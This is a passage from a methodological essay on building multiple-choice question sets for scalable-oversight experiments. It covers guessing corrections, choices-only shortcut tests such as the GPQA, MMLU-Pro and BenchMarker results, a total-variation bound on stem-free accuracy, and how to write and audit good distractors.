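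People may rarely guess on some tests. Andra and Magnano analysed mathematics questions from entrance tests at the University of Turin and found no evidence of systematic guessing, although wrong answers carried no penalty. One possible reason is that candidates who make a calculation mistake often find their wrong answer among the distractors, so they don't need to guess. Many GPQA questions also require calculation. If people rarely guess on those either, subtracting a fixed allowance for luck would penalise them for guesses they never made.

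Researchers could ask people to skip questions they can't answer and deduct a third of a point for each wrong answer. *To Guess or Not to Guess* shows from the scoring rule that answering is still always at least as good as skipping for someone who wants the highest expected score. A random guess leaves the expected score unchanged, and a guess after ruling out even one option raises it. Frary adds that some candidates skip questions on which they could have ruled out an option, because they are timid or wrongly believe that the rule punishes guessing. The score then partly measures a person's attitude to risk, which is irrelevant to a study of oversight.

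### Asking about every option

Elimination testing, which Coombs proposed in 1953, is a more direct way to find out what people can rule out. Candidates cross out every option they believe is wrong. On a four-option question, they gain one point for each distractor they cross out and lose three if they cross out the correct answer. Scores run from −3 to 3. A score of 0 indicates complete ignorance, 1 or 2 indicates partial knowledge, and a negative score indicates mistaken belief.

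Lau, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness of Number Right Elimination Testing (NRET) Scoring Method for Multiple-Choice Items*, tested a version of elimination testing in which candidates also choose one option as their answer and mark each of the others as wrong or unsure. They gave 40 mathematics and 40 science questions to 449 Malaysian secondary school students. The new scores were more reliable, meaning more consistent across a test's questions, than a plain count of correct answers. However, they calculated the plain count from the same responses, so the students never took the test under ordinary instructions. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that the best method depended on the content of the test.

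For oversight research, the individual marks would be more useful than the total. If non-expert validators marked the distractors they could rule out, the experimenter could estimate a judge's baseline for each pair of answers before running any debates. The marks would also show which distractor misleads people most often. Marking distractors takes more of the validators' time, but far less than repeating a debate experiment because the judges had a baseline of 67%.

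### Lucky matches in validation

Guessing also affects which questions end up in the set. When an expert validator agrees with the answer key, the researchers take it as evidence that the key is right and that an expert can answer the question. With four options, an expert who guesses agrees with the key one time in four. If two experts guess, both agree with it one time in 16, or one time in four if each has narrowed the choice to the keyed answer and one other option.

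A question with the wrong option marked as correct also has a one-in-16 chance of passing if both experts guess. The chance is higher if the question's writer made a mistake that other specialists tend to make.

Some of the questions that pass may owe something to luck. Suppose that GPQA's experts fit the simple model, so that each knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest. If the two experts' knowledge were independent, both would match the key on 42% of questions but both would know the answer on only 28%, so about a third of the matches would involve at least one lucky guess. In practice, experts in the same field tend to know the same things. If the two experts knew exactly the same answers, the lucky share would be only about 5%. The true share depends on how much their knowledge overlaps and how often they could rule out distractors, and neither can be calculated from the average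 of 65%.

GPQA Diamond also requires most of the non-experts to be wrong, so lucky guesses can remove good questions. If three non-experts all guess, the chance that at least two pick the correct answer is 10/64, so the rule would reject about 16% of questions that no non-expert can answer. If each non-expert can rule out one distractor, it would reject 26%. The rule also lets in some questions that are easier than intended, including half of those that each non-expert has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

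This selection makes the surviving questions look harder for non-experts than they are. When all three non-experts guess, half of the surviving questions have one correct guess and half have none, so the recorded non-expert score is one in six, or 17%. A new group of guessers would score 25% on the same questions. A researcher who used the first group's answers as the baseline for an assistance experiment would therefore see an eight-point gain from a new group that received no help.

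If both experts and all three non-experts guessed on 448 questions, about 24 questions would meet the Diamond rule on average. This shows that passing the rule once is weak evidence about any single question, but it doesn't estimate how many of the 198 questions in Diamond are poor, because GPQA's experts were clearly not guessing on everything. A third expert would cut the chance that all the experts match the key by guessing to one in 64, but would require more specialist time on every question.

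### Lucky matches without options

An exact-answer question can give stronger evidence from the same two experts. The guessing formula still applies if k stands for the number of answers a guesser would consider equally plausible. The last column of the next table again assumes an expert who knows 53% of the answers.

| Format | Chance that a guess matches the key | Chance that two guesses both match | Share of an expert's matches that reflect knowledge |
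|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 1 in 4 | 70% |
| Four options | 25% | 1 in 16 | 82% |
| Exact answer, 4 plausible values | 25% | 1 in 16 | 82% |
| Exact answer, 100 plausible values | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The third row describes questions like the stereoisomer example. Anyone who has taken some chemistry will expect a small whole number, so removing the options 1, 2, 3 and 4 barely reduces the chance of a lucky answer. Questions whose answer is a count, a sign or one of a few named categories have the same weakness. A question that requires an energy to three significant figures doesn't, and neither does GPQA's oscillator question, which requires both a formula and a whole number.

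Plausible answers are seldom equally likely. On the stereoisomer question, many people will apply the textbook rule and answer 4. If 4 were correct, as it is for many similar compounds, they would be right without any luck and without knowing when the rule fails. Question writers can guard against this by choosing cases where the obvious method gives a wrong answer. Two experts can still make the same mistake, and removing the options doesn't prevent this.

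Exact answers don't solve the baseline problem, however. Someone who can rule out distractors but never produce the answer scores close to zero on exact-answer questions, yet could score 67% as an unaided judge once the experimenter adds a wrong answer for a debate. A four-option score corrected for guessing doesn't predict an exact-answer score either. Frary notes that people often recognise an answer they could not have produced, and that there is no theoretical basis for predicting how often. Researchers have to measure the difference by asking the same questions in both formats.

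## Answering from the options alone

A person or a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly at a constant temperature. Nine of the options are numbers in J/K, and the other is just 0. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. But someone who saw only the options might also choose 0, because it is the only one without a unit. Chandak, Goel and colleagues found this example among the questions that a model got right from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025).

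Choices-only accuracy is the score an answerer gets when it sees the options but not the stem. It should be close to chance if the options contain no clues to the answer. Researchers disagree about what a higher score shows about a model's knowledge. In an oversight experiment, a higher score means a judge may be able to pick the right answer without listening to anyone.

### Earlier tests with part of the input missing

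The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, trace the idea to two papers from 2018. Gururangan and colleagues found that the way natural language inference datasets were built had left systematic word patterns in them, and Poliak and colleagues showed that models could use such patterns to predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone.

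Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on four multiple-choice sets with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They calculated the probability Gopher assigned to the text of each option, averaged over its length, and took the most probable option as the answer. They did this once with the question and once without it.

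| Set | Chance level | Options only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a short story continues) | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA (how to do everyday tasks) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa (people's feelings and motives) | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

On PIQA, seeing the question raised the score by only seven points. Options-only scores on HellaSwag and PIQA rose with model size. The smallest version, with 44 million parameters, scored 26% on HellaSwag, so a researcher testing only that version would have concluded that the options alone did not help a model find the answer.

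### Prompting, training and voting

The easiest version of the test is to show a model only the options and ask it to choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did this with 12 models, telling them to use any strategy necessary. The models answered 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC.

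Letting the models reason in writing before they answered raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and set, compared with at least 25 when the models could also see the stem. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning did about as well without the stem as with it, so their ordinary scores may depend little on the questions. Reasoning widened the gap between their scores with and without the stem.

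Song and Park mask every token of the stem instead of deleting the stem. The layout of the prompt stays the same, so a lower score can't be due to an unfamiliar format.

In a second version, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on a set's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained it on a random half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column of the table shows the scores corrected for guessing.

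| Set | Chance level | Options only, after training | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the model received neither the image nor the question. MMLU has the lowest corrected score, probably in part because its questions come from examinations written for people. MMLU-Pro adds distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, and its corrected score is almost twice MMLU's.

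Two of the other sets are revisions meant to make questions harder to answer from the options alone. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, originally had questions that could often be answered by picking the odd one out. Its creators responded with a second version that has only one wrong option per question, but the trained model still scored 83% on it. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues selected after finding that models could score up to 70% on HellaSwag when prompted without the question. Prompted models do worse on the subset, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model did better on it than on the original. The selection seems to have removed the patterns that prompted models use but left others in place.

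A third version combines several strong models, because one model's answers can be erratic when it doesn't see the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues take a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also ask each model to guess the missing question.

### GPQA

Oversight researchers use GPQA more than any of the sets in the table, but Chandak and colleagues quote no choices-only score for it. They say its creators took explicit measures against such shortcuts, and contrast it with SuperGPQA, which other researchers built with the help of language models. Song and Park also list GPQA among the sets designed to resist shortcut reasoning. Neither remark is a measurement, and *BenchMarker* audits SuperGPQA but not GPQA.

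Some indirect evidence suggests that GPQA's options reveal little about which answer is correct. Jiang and colleagues' unaided judges saw all four options and still scored about chance on GPQA questions, so they evidently found no usable cue. However, one of two strong models had answered each of these questions incorrectly, so the sample probably underrepresents questions with an obvious cue, which would have helped both models. The rule for selecting GPQA Diamond should also remove questions with cues that people notice, because it disqualified any question that most of the non-expert validators answered correctly.

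This selection would not catch a faint pattern that shows up only across hundreds of questions. A direct test on Diamond would not be very sensitive either. Splitting its 198 questions evenly between training and testing would leave 99 for the test, and a score of 25% on that many questions has a margin of error of about nine points. Prompting a model with all 448 questions in the full set would reduce the margin to four points, but prompting fails to detect many of the patterns that training can detect.

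### Why the score is a lower bound

Given only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training and 41% on the same options after training. Training on thousands of questions let the model learn regularities that it did not use when it was prompted with one set of options at a time.

A different classifier might have found still more. With two options, there is an exact expression for the best score that anyone could achieve without the stem. Suppose the two options appear in random order. Let P(z) be the probability of seeing the ordered pair z when the correct answer comes first, and Q(z) the probability of seeing the same pair when the correct answer comes second. The best strategy is to choose the first option whenever P(z) is larger than Q(z), and otherwise the second. Each order is equally likely, so:

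best accuracy = ½ × Σ max(P(z), Q(z))

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. P and Q each add up to 1, so the sum of the larger values is 1 + TV, and:

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

The total variation distance (TV) between correct and wrong answers ranges from 0, when they look just alike and nobody can score above 50%, to 1, when they never look alike and a perfect score is possible.

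For example, suppose the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs and the options differ in no other way. The first option is longer with probability 0.7 when it is correct and 0.3 when it is wrong. TV is 0.4 and the best accuracy is 70%, reached by always picking the longer option. Now suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, regardless of length, a missing unit also gives the answer away. Someone who spots both cues can score 20 + (80 × 0.7) = 76%. A classifier that has learned only about length still scores 70%, and that score doesn't show that it missed a cue.

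On average, a classifier can equal the best possible accuracy but never exceed it. TruthfulQA v2 has two options, so a score of 83% implies a TV of at least 0.66. This bound equals the score corrected for guessing, since both are twice the accuracy minus one. With more than two options, the best strategy is still to pick the option most likely to be correct given the whole list, and any classifier's score is still a lower bound on the best accuracy.

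Chandak and colleagues also show how a failed test can mislead. They repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, but its training failed on the ten-option sets, and it scored no better there than it would have by always choosing the same letter. A researcher who had used only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA contain no cues.

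The bound may not hold for a measured score, which can exceed the true best accuracy by luck, especially on a small test. P and Q must also describe the process that produces the questions, not just one finished list, because anyone who has memorised the answer key can score 100% on a fixed list. The training and test questions therefore have to be different. Chandak and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on the share of questions that can be solved without the stem, which is slightly too strong because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. For MMLU-Pro, 34% is a better estimate of that share than 41%.

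The formula also doesn't account for how an answerer tells the options apart, so a missing unit and a well-informed guess about the topic count toward TV in the same way.

### Surface cues or a reconstructed question

*BenchMarker* gives an example with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer from the other three options, which don't degrade, that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The second approach uses some of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

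Chandak and colleagues treat any above-chance accuracy from the options alone as a reason to doubt that a multiple-choice score measures the ability to answer questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger think this conclusion is hasty. They read 180 explanations that three models wrote for their choices-only answers on ARC, half for correct answers and half for wrong ones, and sorted the strategies into five kinds. Some explanations relied on superficial features, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number, and these were associated with wrong answers. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false in themselves, looked for what several options had in common, or tried to infer the missing question.

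When a model tried to infer the missing question and answered correctly, its inferred question meant the same as the real one in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%.

These differences don't prove that the models worked out the question first. A model might pick an option because of a surface cue and then invent a question to fit it. If the cue led to the correct option, the invented question would be more likely to resemble the real one. The models may also have remembered some questions from their training data. No inferred question matched the original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule out memorization, and the later *BenchMarker* audit found 38% of its ARC sample and 45% of its MMLU sample on the web.

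A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. The models usually kept the same answer when asked to reason, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time, and the explanations mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. The researchers regard the explanations as soft evidence, which seems right.

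In one case, the researchers tested an explanation by changing one of the options. The stem asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong. This result is stronger evidence than the explanation alone, but it comes from a single question.

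### When the model can see the stem

A model that can answer from surface cues in the options may not rely on them when it also sees the question. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend subtracting the options-only score from the ordinary score to see how much a model understands. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, object that this assumes the model uses the same shortcut in both conditions. A student who could guess the answer from the options might still read the question and work it out.

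The test for answering from the options alone paired questions that had the same two options but different correct answers. If the options are "the sun" and "the rain", the sun is correct for one question and the rain for the other. Anyone who ignores the stem will give the same answer both times and be right exactly once. In the formula, P and Q are identical, so TV is 0.

The researchers looked for such pairs among 7,611 common-sense questions from six existing sets. They linked two questions if the correct answer to each meant nearly the same as a distractor of the other, then chose the largest collection of linked pairs in which no question appeared twice. This gave them 820 questions, and they did not have to write any new ones.

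Twelve language models answered both the original questions and the paired ones, with the stem present. A model that depended on cues much more than the others should have fallen in the ranking on the paired questions, but the ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on how many examples the prompt contained. This means that only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

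This is good evidence that cues did not determine the ranking, but weaker evidence about the scores, because if all 12 models had relied on cues to a similar extent, they could all have lost accuracy without changing rank. The models were also early ones, such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon, and the questions tested common sense. A model that can already answer a question has little use for a cue, and models and judges will less often be able to answer graduate-level science questions.

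### Counting only the problematic cases

*BenchMarker* measures whether models answer from cues or by inferring the question. The three models reason step by step from the options, choose an answer and then guess the question. GPT-5 compares the guess with the real stem. The toolkit counts a question as having a shortcut only if the models choose the correct option and the inferred question differs in meaning from the real one.

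To check the comparison step, a researcher labelled 271 questions, recording whether the inferred and real questions tested the same thing. GPT-5 agreed with these labels 82% of the time, whereas always answering "no shortcut" would have matched them 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.61. A second researcher labelled 50 of the questions and agreed with the first on 84%, so GPT-5 did nearly as well as another person. However, this check only tests whether the toolkit can tell that two questions differ, not whether the models used a cue when the questions differed.

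The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 sets. The effect was clearest on TruthfulQA, where the models answered 83% of questions correctly without the stem but the toolkit found shortcuts in only 6%. (Chandak and colleagues' 83% is a separate result, from a trained model.) The share of questions with shortcuts averaged 13% across the sets, ranging from 4% for CommonsenseQA and QASC to 23% for Social IQa. It was 10% for SuperGPQA. The paper gives different rates in different places for MMLU (9% and 12%) and HellaSwag (14% and 31%).

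Some of these shortcuts are probably lucky guesses. If the models cannot infer the question and pick an option at random, their inferred question won't match the original, and the toolkit will flag every question they get right. With four options, at least two of three independent guessers will be right on 16% of questions. The rates of 20% and 21% for two sets of mathematics problems may therefore be largely luck, since a list of numbers gives little information about the problem. With ten options, the rate expected from guessing falls to 3%, so SuperGPQA's 10% is harder to explain by luck unless the three models tend to make the same guesses.

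The number of options also complicates comparisons between sets. Luck should produce fewer flags when there are more options, so two sets could have equal rates even if the one with more options contains more real cues. This could explain why MMLU and MMLU-Pro both have a rate of 12%, even though Chandak and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, is easier to answer without the stem.

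The audit also tested whether flagged questions were easier for ten models that could see the stem. On average, the models scored 73% on flagged questions and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking. If the flags had mostly marked cues that models use, accuracy would probably have been higher on the flagged questions. SuperGPQA was the exception, with 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the rest. It is also the closest of the 12 sets to the questions that oversight experiments use.

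The count can also be too low. A model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink may still guess afterwards that the question was about recycling, and the toolkit will then treat the answer as legitimate. The toolkit also relies on prompted models, so it can't detect patterns that only a trained classifier would learn. The 6% for TruthfulQA and the 66% implied by Chandak and colleagues' classifier on the second version of TruthfulQA measure different things.

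### What a high score means for a judge

The dispute over whether multiple-choice scores measure what models know matters less in an oversight experiment, because the judge normally sees the question and doesn't need to infer it. The arguments are unnecessary if the judge can pick the right answer by its wording, or knows enough to work out the question from the options and answer it. Researchers can fix a badly worded option by rewriting it, but if the judge can answer the question unaided, they need to replace the question or use a less knowledgeable judge.

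Suppose an experimenter has 100 two-option questions, and a surface cue gives away the answer to 20 of them. A judge who knows nothing about the subject but notices the cues, working alone, would get those 20 right and guess half of the other 80 correctly on average, for a score of 60%.

In assigned consultancy, suppose the judge believes the adviser unless a cue points the other way. The judge is right in all 50 sessions where the adviser defends the correct answer and in about ten of the 50 where the adviser defends the wrong one. Accuracy is again 60%, and the study would report that the judge caught a fifth of the dishonest advisers, even though the judge weighed no arguments.

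Cues can also make debate look less useful than it is. If arguments raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to 80% on the other 80 questions, the total score is 20 + 64 = 84%. This is 24 points above the unaided score, although debate added 30 points on those 80 questions. An unaided baseline on the same pairs of answers therefore keeps the experimenter from crediting debate with the cue's effect, but the measured gain still understates how much debate helps on the questions the cue doesn't answer.

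An experimenter can run a choices-only test alongside that baseline to see where a high unaided score comes from. The test should use the two answers that the judge will see, because reducing four options to two changes the cues. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out, but they can still differ in length or style. TruthfulQA v2 shows that two options can be very easy to tell apart.

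This test will always show more clearly that the options give away the answer than that they don't. With 200 pairs, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, and a better classifier might find a cue that the first one missed. The near-even odds that Michael and colleagues' judges gave before reading any arguments suggest that people did not notice strong cues in those story questions, though a model might still learn patterns that they missed.

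Learned patterns become a more serious problem if researchers train the judge, which Kenton and colleagues suspect would help. The judge would be trained to pick the correct one of two answers, with the answer key as feedback. Chandak and colleagues trained a model in a very similar way, but without the stem or a transcript. The judge's accuracy could rise because it has learned to evaluate arguments or because it has learned what correct answers look like. To separate these effects, researchers could train a second model on the same pairs without the stem or transcript and check how much of the improvement remains.

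Balepur and Rudinger's pairing method offers more protection, because it makes the options useless on their own. The stereoisomer question can be paired with one about 2,3-dibromopentane, a similar molecule whose two halves differ, so the answer is 4 instead of 3. With 3 and 4 as the options for both questions, someone who ignores the stem scores exactly 50%. Writing such pairs would take specialists more effort in most fields, and searching existing questions for pairs, as Balepur and Rudinger did, would probably find few in a set as small as GPQA.

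Exact-answer questions have no options to test, but an experimenter who uses one in a debate must supply a wrong answer. If a faulty program generates that answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems, it may be a negative number or a long decimal when the correct answer is 12, and a judge may be able to choose correctly without reading the problem.

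## What makes a wrong option good or bad

A distractor must be definitely wrong, because otherwise someone who picks it may be right and still lose the mark. It must attract people who know something about the topic but not enough to answer, because an option that nobody would choose doesn't make the question harder. It should match the correct answer in length, style and detail, so that nobody can tell them apart without reading the question. For a debate, a debater must also be able to make a case for it that the judge can't dismiss immediately.

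A wrong option should be both tempting and definitely incorrect, but these requirements conflict. The most tempting wrong answers are usually close to the truth. Many would be correct if the question were slightly different, so a small mistake in the question's wording can make them correct. An obviously wrong option avoids this risk but doesn't test the judge.

### A poor set and a good set

Suppose a physicist writes this question: "Five identical, non-interacting particles of spin 3/2 share a one-dimensional box. The lowest possible energy of one such particle alone in the box is E. What is the lowest total energy of the five?" The energy levels are E, 4E, 9E and so on, and each can hold at most four of these particles. Four particles therefore take the lowest level and the fifth takes the next, for a total of 4E + 4E = 8E.

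| | Poor set | Good set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8E, with four particles in the lowest level and one in the next | 8E |
| Distractor | 0 | 5E |
| Distractor | −5E | 19E |
| Distractor | More than 5E | 55E |

In the poor set, the correct answer is the longest option and the only one with an explanation, so a person might choose it without reading the stem. Anyone who knows that a particle in a box always has positive energy can rule out 0 and −5E. The option "More than 5E" is also true, so the question has two defensible answers.

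Each distractor in the good set comes from a specific mistake. Someone who puts all five particles in the lowest level gets 5E, and someone who allows only one per level gets 55E. The rule for electrons, two per level, gives 2E + 8E + 9E = 19E. For a debate, 19E is the best distractor because many judges will remember the rule from school chemistry, and the opposing debater can explain that it fails here because it depends on electrons having spin 1/2.

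The same distractor would be a bad one if the stem were worded differently. If the writer had asked about five electrons, 19E would be correct. If the stem gave no spin, a physicist might reasonably assume 1/2 and choose 19E. The reviewing expert therefore has to check every distractor against the exact wording of the stem. A distractor can be arguable because it rests on an error that is hard to notice or because the question is ambiguous, and in the second case a judge who accepts it has not been fooled.

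### How many distractors work

Guides for teachers recommend basing each distractor on a common misconception, but few questions have three equally tempting misconceptions. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) examined 514 four-option questions from seven nursing exams at a university in Hong Kong. It counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and it was more popular with the weakest 27% than with the strongest 27%.

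Only 52% of the 1,542 distractors met both conditions, and 10% were never chosen. Of the questions, 14% had three working distractors and 12% had none. Most of the teachers had little training in writing questions, but Tarrant and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier review by Haladyna and Downing, in which about two-thirds of four-option questions had only one or two working distractors.

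The figures are rough, because some of the exams had only 73 students. In a class of that size, one student's choice can decide whether a distractor reaches 5%, and the strongest and weakest groups contain about 20 students each. The threshold is also too strict for easy questions. If 91% of students answer correctly, the other 9% are too few for three distractors to reach 5% each. The testing guidelines that Song and Park cite make an exception for questions that more than 90% of people get right.

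Expert question sets rarely collect enough answers for this check. If 5% of people would choose a distractor, 59 people have to answer the question for there to be a 95% chance that at least one picks it. GPQA has three non-experts answer each question, so a distractor that would attract a quarter of all non-experts still has a 42% chance of being chosen by none of the three.

With more answers, comparing experts' choices with non-experts' would be especially useful for oversight research. A distractor that non-experts choose and experts reject is working as intended. If experts choose it as often as non-experts do, it may be correct, and someone should check the answer key.

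### Using models to test distractors

Models are a much cheaper source of answers. Song and Park used their probabilities to measure how strongly the options compete. For each question, they took the probabilities that a model gave to the options it did not choose, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With k options and rescaled probabilities pᵢ:

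H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂(k − 1)

Dividing by log₂(k − 1) scales the result to between 0 and 1. If a model gives its chosen option 80% and the others 10%, 5% and 5%, the rescaled values are 50%, 25% and 25%, and H is 1.5/1.58, or 0.95. If one of the three had nearly all of the remaining probability, H would be close to 0, which may mean that the other two are too weak.

However, different models gave almost unrelated values of H for the same question. Song and Park therefore use H only to describe whole sets, and a writer can't use it to check whether a particular distractor works.

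In their other test, they replaced every distractor with the name of a city. The average accuracy of three small open models on a sample of MMLU questions rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. The stems and correct answers stayed the same, so almost all of the difficulty for these models came from the distractors.

If models still get a question wrong when its wrong options are city names, the question may have another fault. Song and Park reviewed 30 such questions from four sets and found possible faults in nine, including three wrong answer keys. Another 15 asked which option did *not* fit a description, so the city names were also correct. In the remaining six, a city name happened to be a plausible answer.

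The city-name test is precise at finding faulty questions but misses most of them. Experts had reviewed 373 of the MMLU questions for another project and found flaws in nine. The test flagged only two of the 373, both among those nine.

### Borrowing options from other questions

An option borrowed from another exam question has realistic wording and often belongs to the right topic, but it is only known to be wrong for its original question. In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) tested borrowing by adding five such options to each of 12,000 Turkish questions that already had five. A program collected up to 100 candidates from similar questions in the same subject, and a language model had to pick five, even if none was suitable.

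GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of the questions in both forms, with an accuracy of 93.7% with five options and 83.1% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses would explain only a small part of this drop, because someone who knew 92.1% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 93.7% with five options and 92.9% with ten. The model chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions that it got right with five options and wrong with ten.

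The loss was concentrated in questions with negative stems, as in Song and Park's test. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on the 250 questions that a keyword search marked as negative and by 5.9 points on the others. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal, a borrowed option that names a fish is also correct.

Two reviewers then checked a sample of 200 questions, about half of them with negative stems. One judged both the keyed answer and a borrowed option defensible on 43 questions. The other found 15 such questions and left 25 of the 200 unresolved. Bayram does not treat these counts as error rates, because the reviewers were not subject experts, may have used AI tools, and corrected their records in light of each other's answers. The order of the options also changed between the two versions, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Bayram does not claim that the ten-option scores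 measure knowledge better, and advises against ranking models by them.

The borrowed options are also shorter than the originals, averaging 18 characters compared with 24. The correct answer is never a borrowed option, so length gives a slight clue to it.

### Distractors written by models

A language model can write new distractors for each stem, which avoids the mismatch that comes with borrowing them. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about H₂O for which an older method proposed carbon, nitrogen and helium. Hydrogen and oxygen would be better, because someone who half remembers what water consists of might choose one of them.

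Researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, by now an old model, write distractors after giving it five similar questions with their original distractors as examples. Six specialists rated the difficulty of distractors for 30 questions on a five-point scale. The model's distractors scored 3.51 and the original ones 3.28. When the model also had to write a rationale, its distractors scored 3.15. Thirty questions are too few to establish such small differences, and a difficulty rating does not measure how many people a distractor would mislead.

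*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn existing scientific questions and answers into multiple-choice questions. Three master's students checked 50 of the chemistry questions and gave them an average correctness score of 0.92. In the other 8% of their judgements, the students reported a scientific error or an option clearly better than the one marked correct. This error rate is high for a question set that serves as the answer key in an oversight experiment.

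Gu and colleagues also tested whether the options gave the answers away. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified version of each question without its scientific context, and it got 22% right, which they describe as close to random guessing. This is more reassuring than a low choices-only score would be, because the model also saw part of the question and still found no usable cue. But training might still have revealed cues, as it did with MMLU-Pro.

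It is hard for a writer to notice when one option is much more widely written about than the others, as Paris is compared with Tallinn and Antananarivo. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether correct answers tend to be the more widely discussed option. They searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest in meaning to all the options together, without the stem, and matched each passage to the most similar option. They counted the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

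The table shows how often the most prevalent option was correct, in points above or below chance.

| Who wrote the distractors | Biopsychology, 3 options | Biopsychology, 4 options | Immunopharmacology, 4 options | SciQ (general science), 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.9 | +5.9 | +2.4 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | +8.7 | +13.5 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
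| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −5.6 |

All three models had the same simple instructions, so the size of this cue depends on which model writes the distractors. A result below chance is also a cue, but a weak one. On SciQ with GPT-OSS-120B's distractors, someone who avoided the most prevalent option and guessed among the other three would be right 27% of the time.

Human judges may not be able to use this cue. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people only the options and asked which term the general public would recognise most widely. On most sets, people did not favour the correct answers. A model judge trained on much of Wikipedia might be better at using the cue, but the study did not test this.

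### Repairs that add new flaws

Teachers also check questions against lists of item-writing rules. Balepur and colleagues built *BenchMarker*, which uses a language model to check each question against 19 of these rules. The rules require a single correct answer, plausible distractors, and options that fit the grammar of the stem. They also forbid "none of the above" and require numerical options to be in order.

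The checks are useful but unreliable for individual questions. On questions from AI benchmarks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with 82% of human labels, compared with 74% for always answering "no flaw". The toolkit is more informative for comparing two versions of a question set, because the same checker examines both.

MMLU-Pro, which adds model-written distractors, has a higher share of questions with implausible distractors than MMLU (17% versus 7%) and a higher share with more than one correct answer (22% versus 10%). For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing.

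These figures don't show that the model wrote worse distractors than the people who wrote MMLU's, because a question with more distractors is more likely to have a bad one even if their quality is the same. Suppose that one bad distractor is enough to break a rule, and that every distractor has the same chance of being bad as in MMLU. If 93% of questions with three distractors have no implausible one, then 0.93³, or 80%, of questions with nine would have none. The share with an implausible distractor would rise from 7% to 20%. By the same calculation, the share with an extra correct answer would rise from 10% to 27%. The audit found slightly lower shares than 20% and 27%, so the added distractors may be about as good as the originals.

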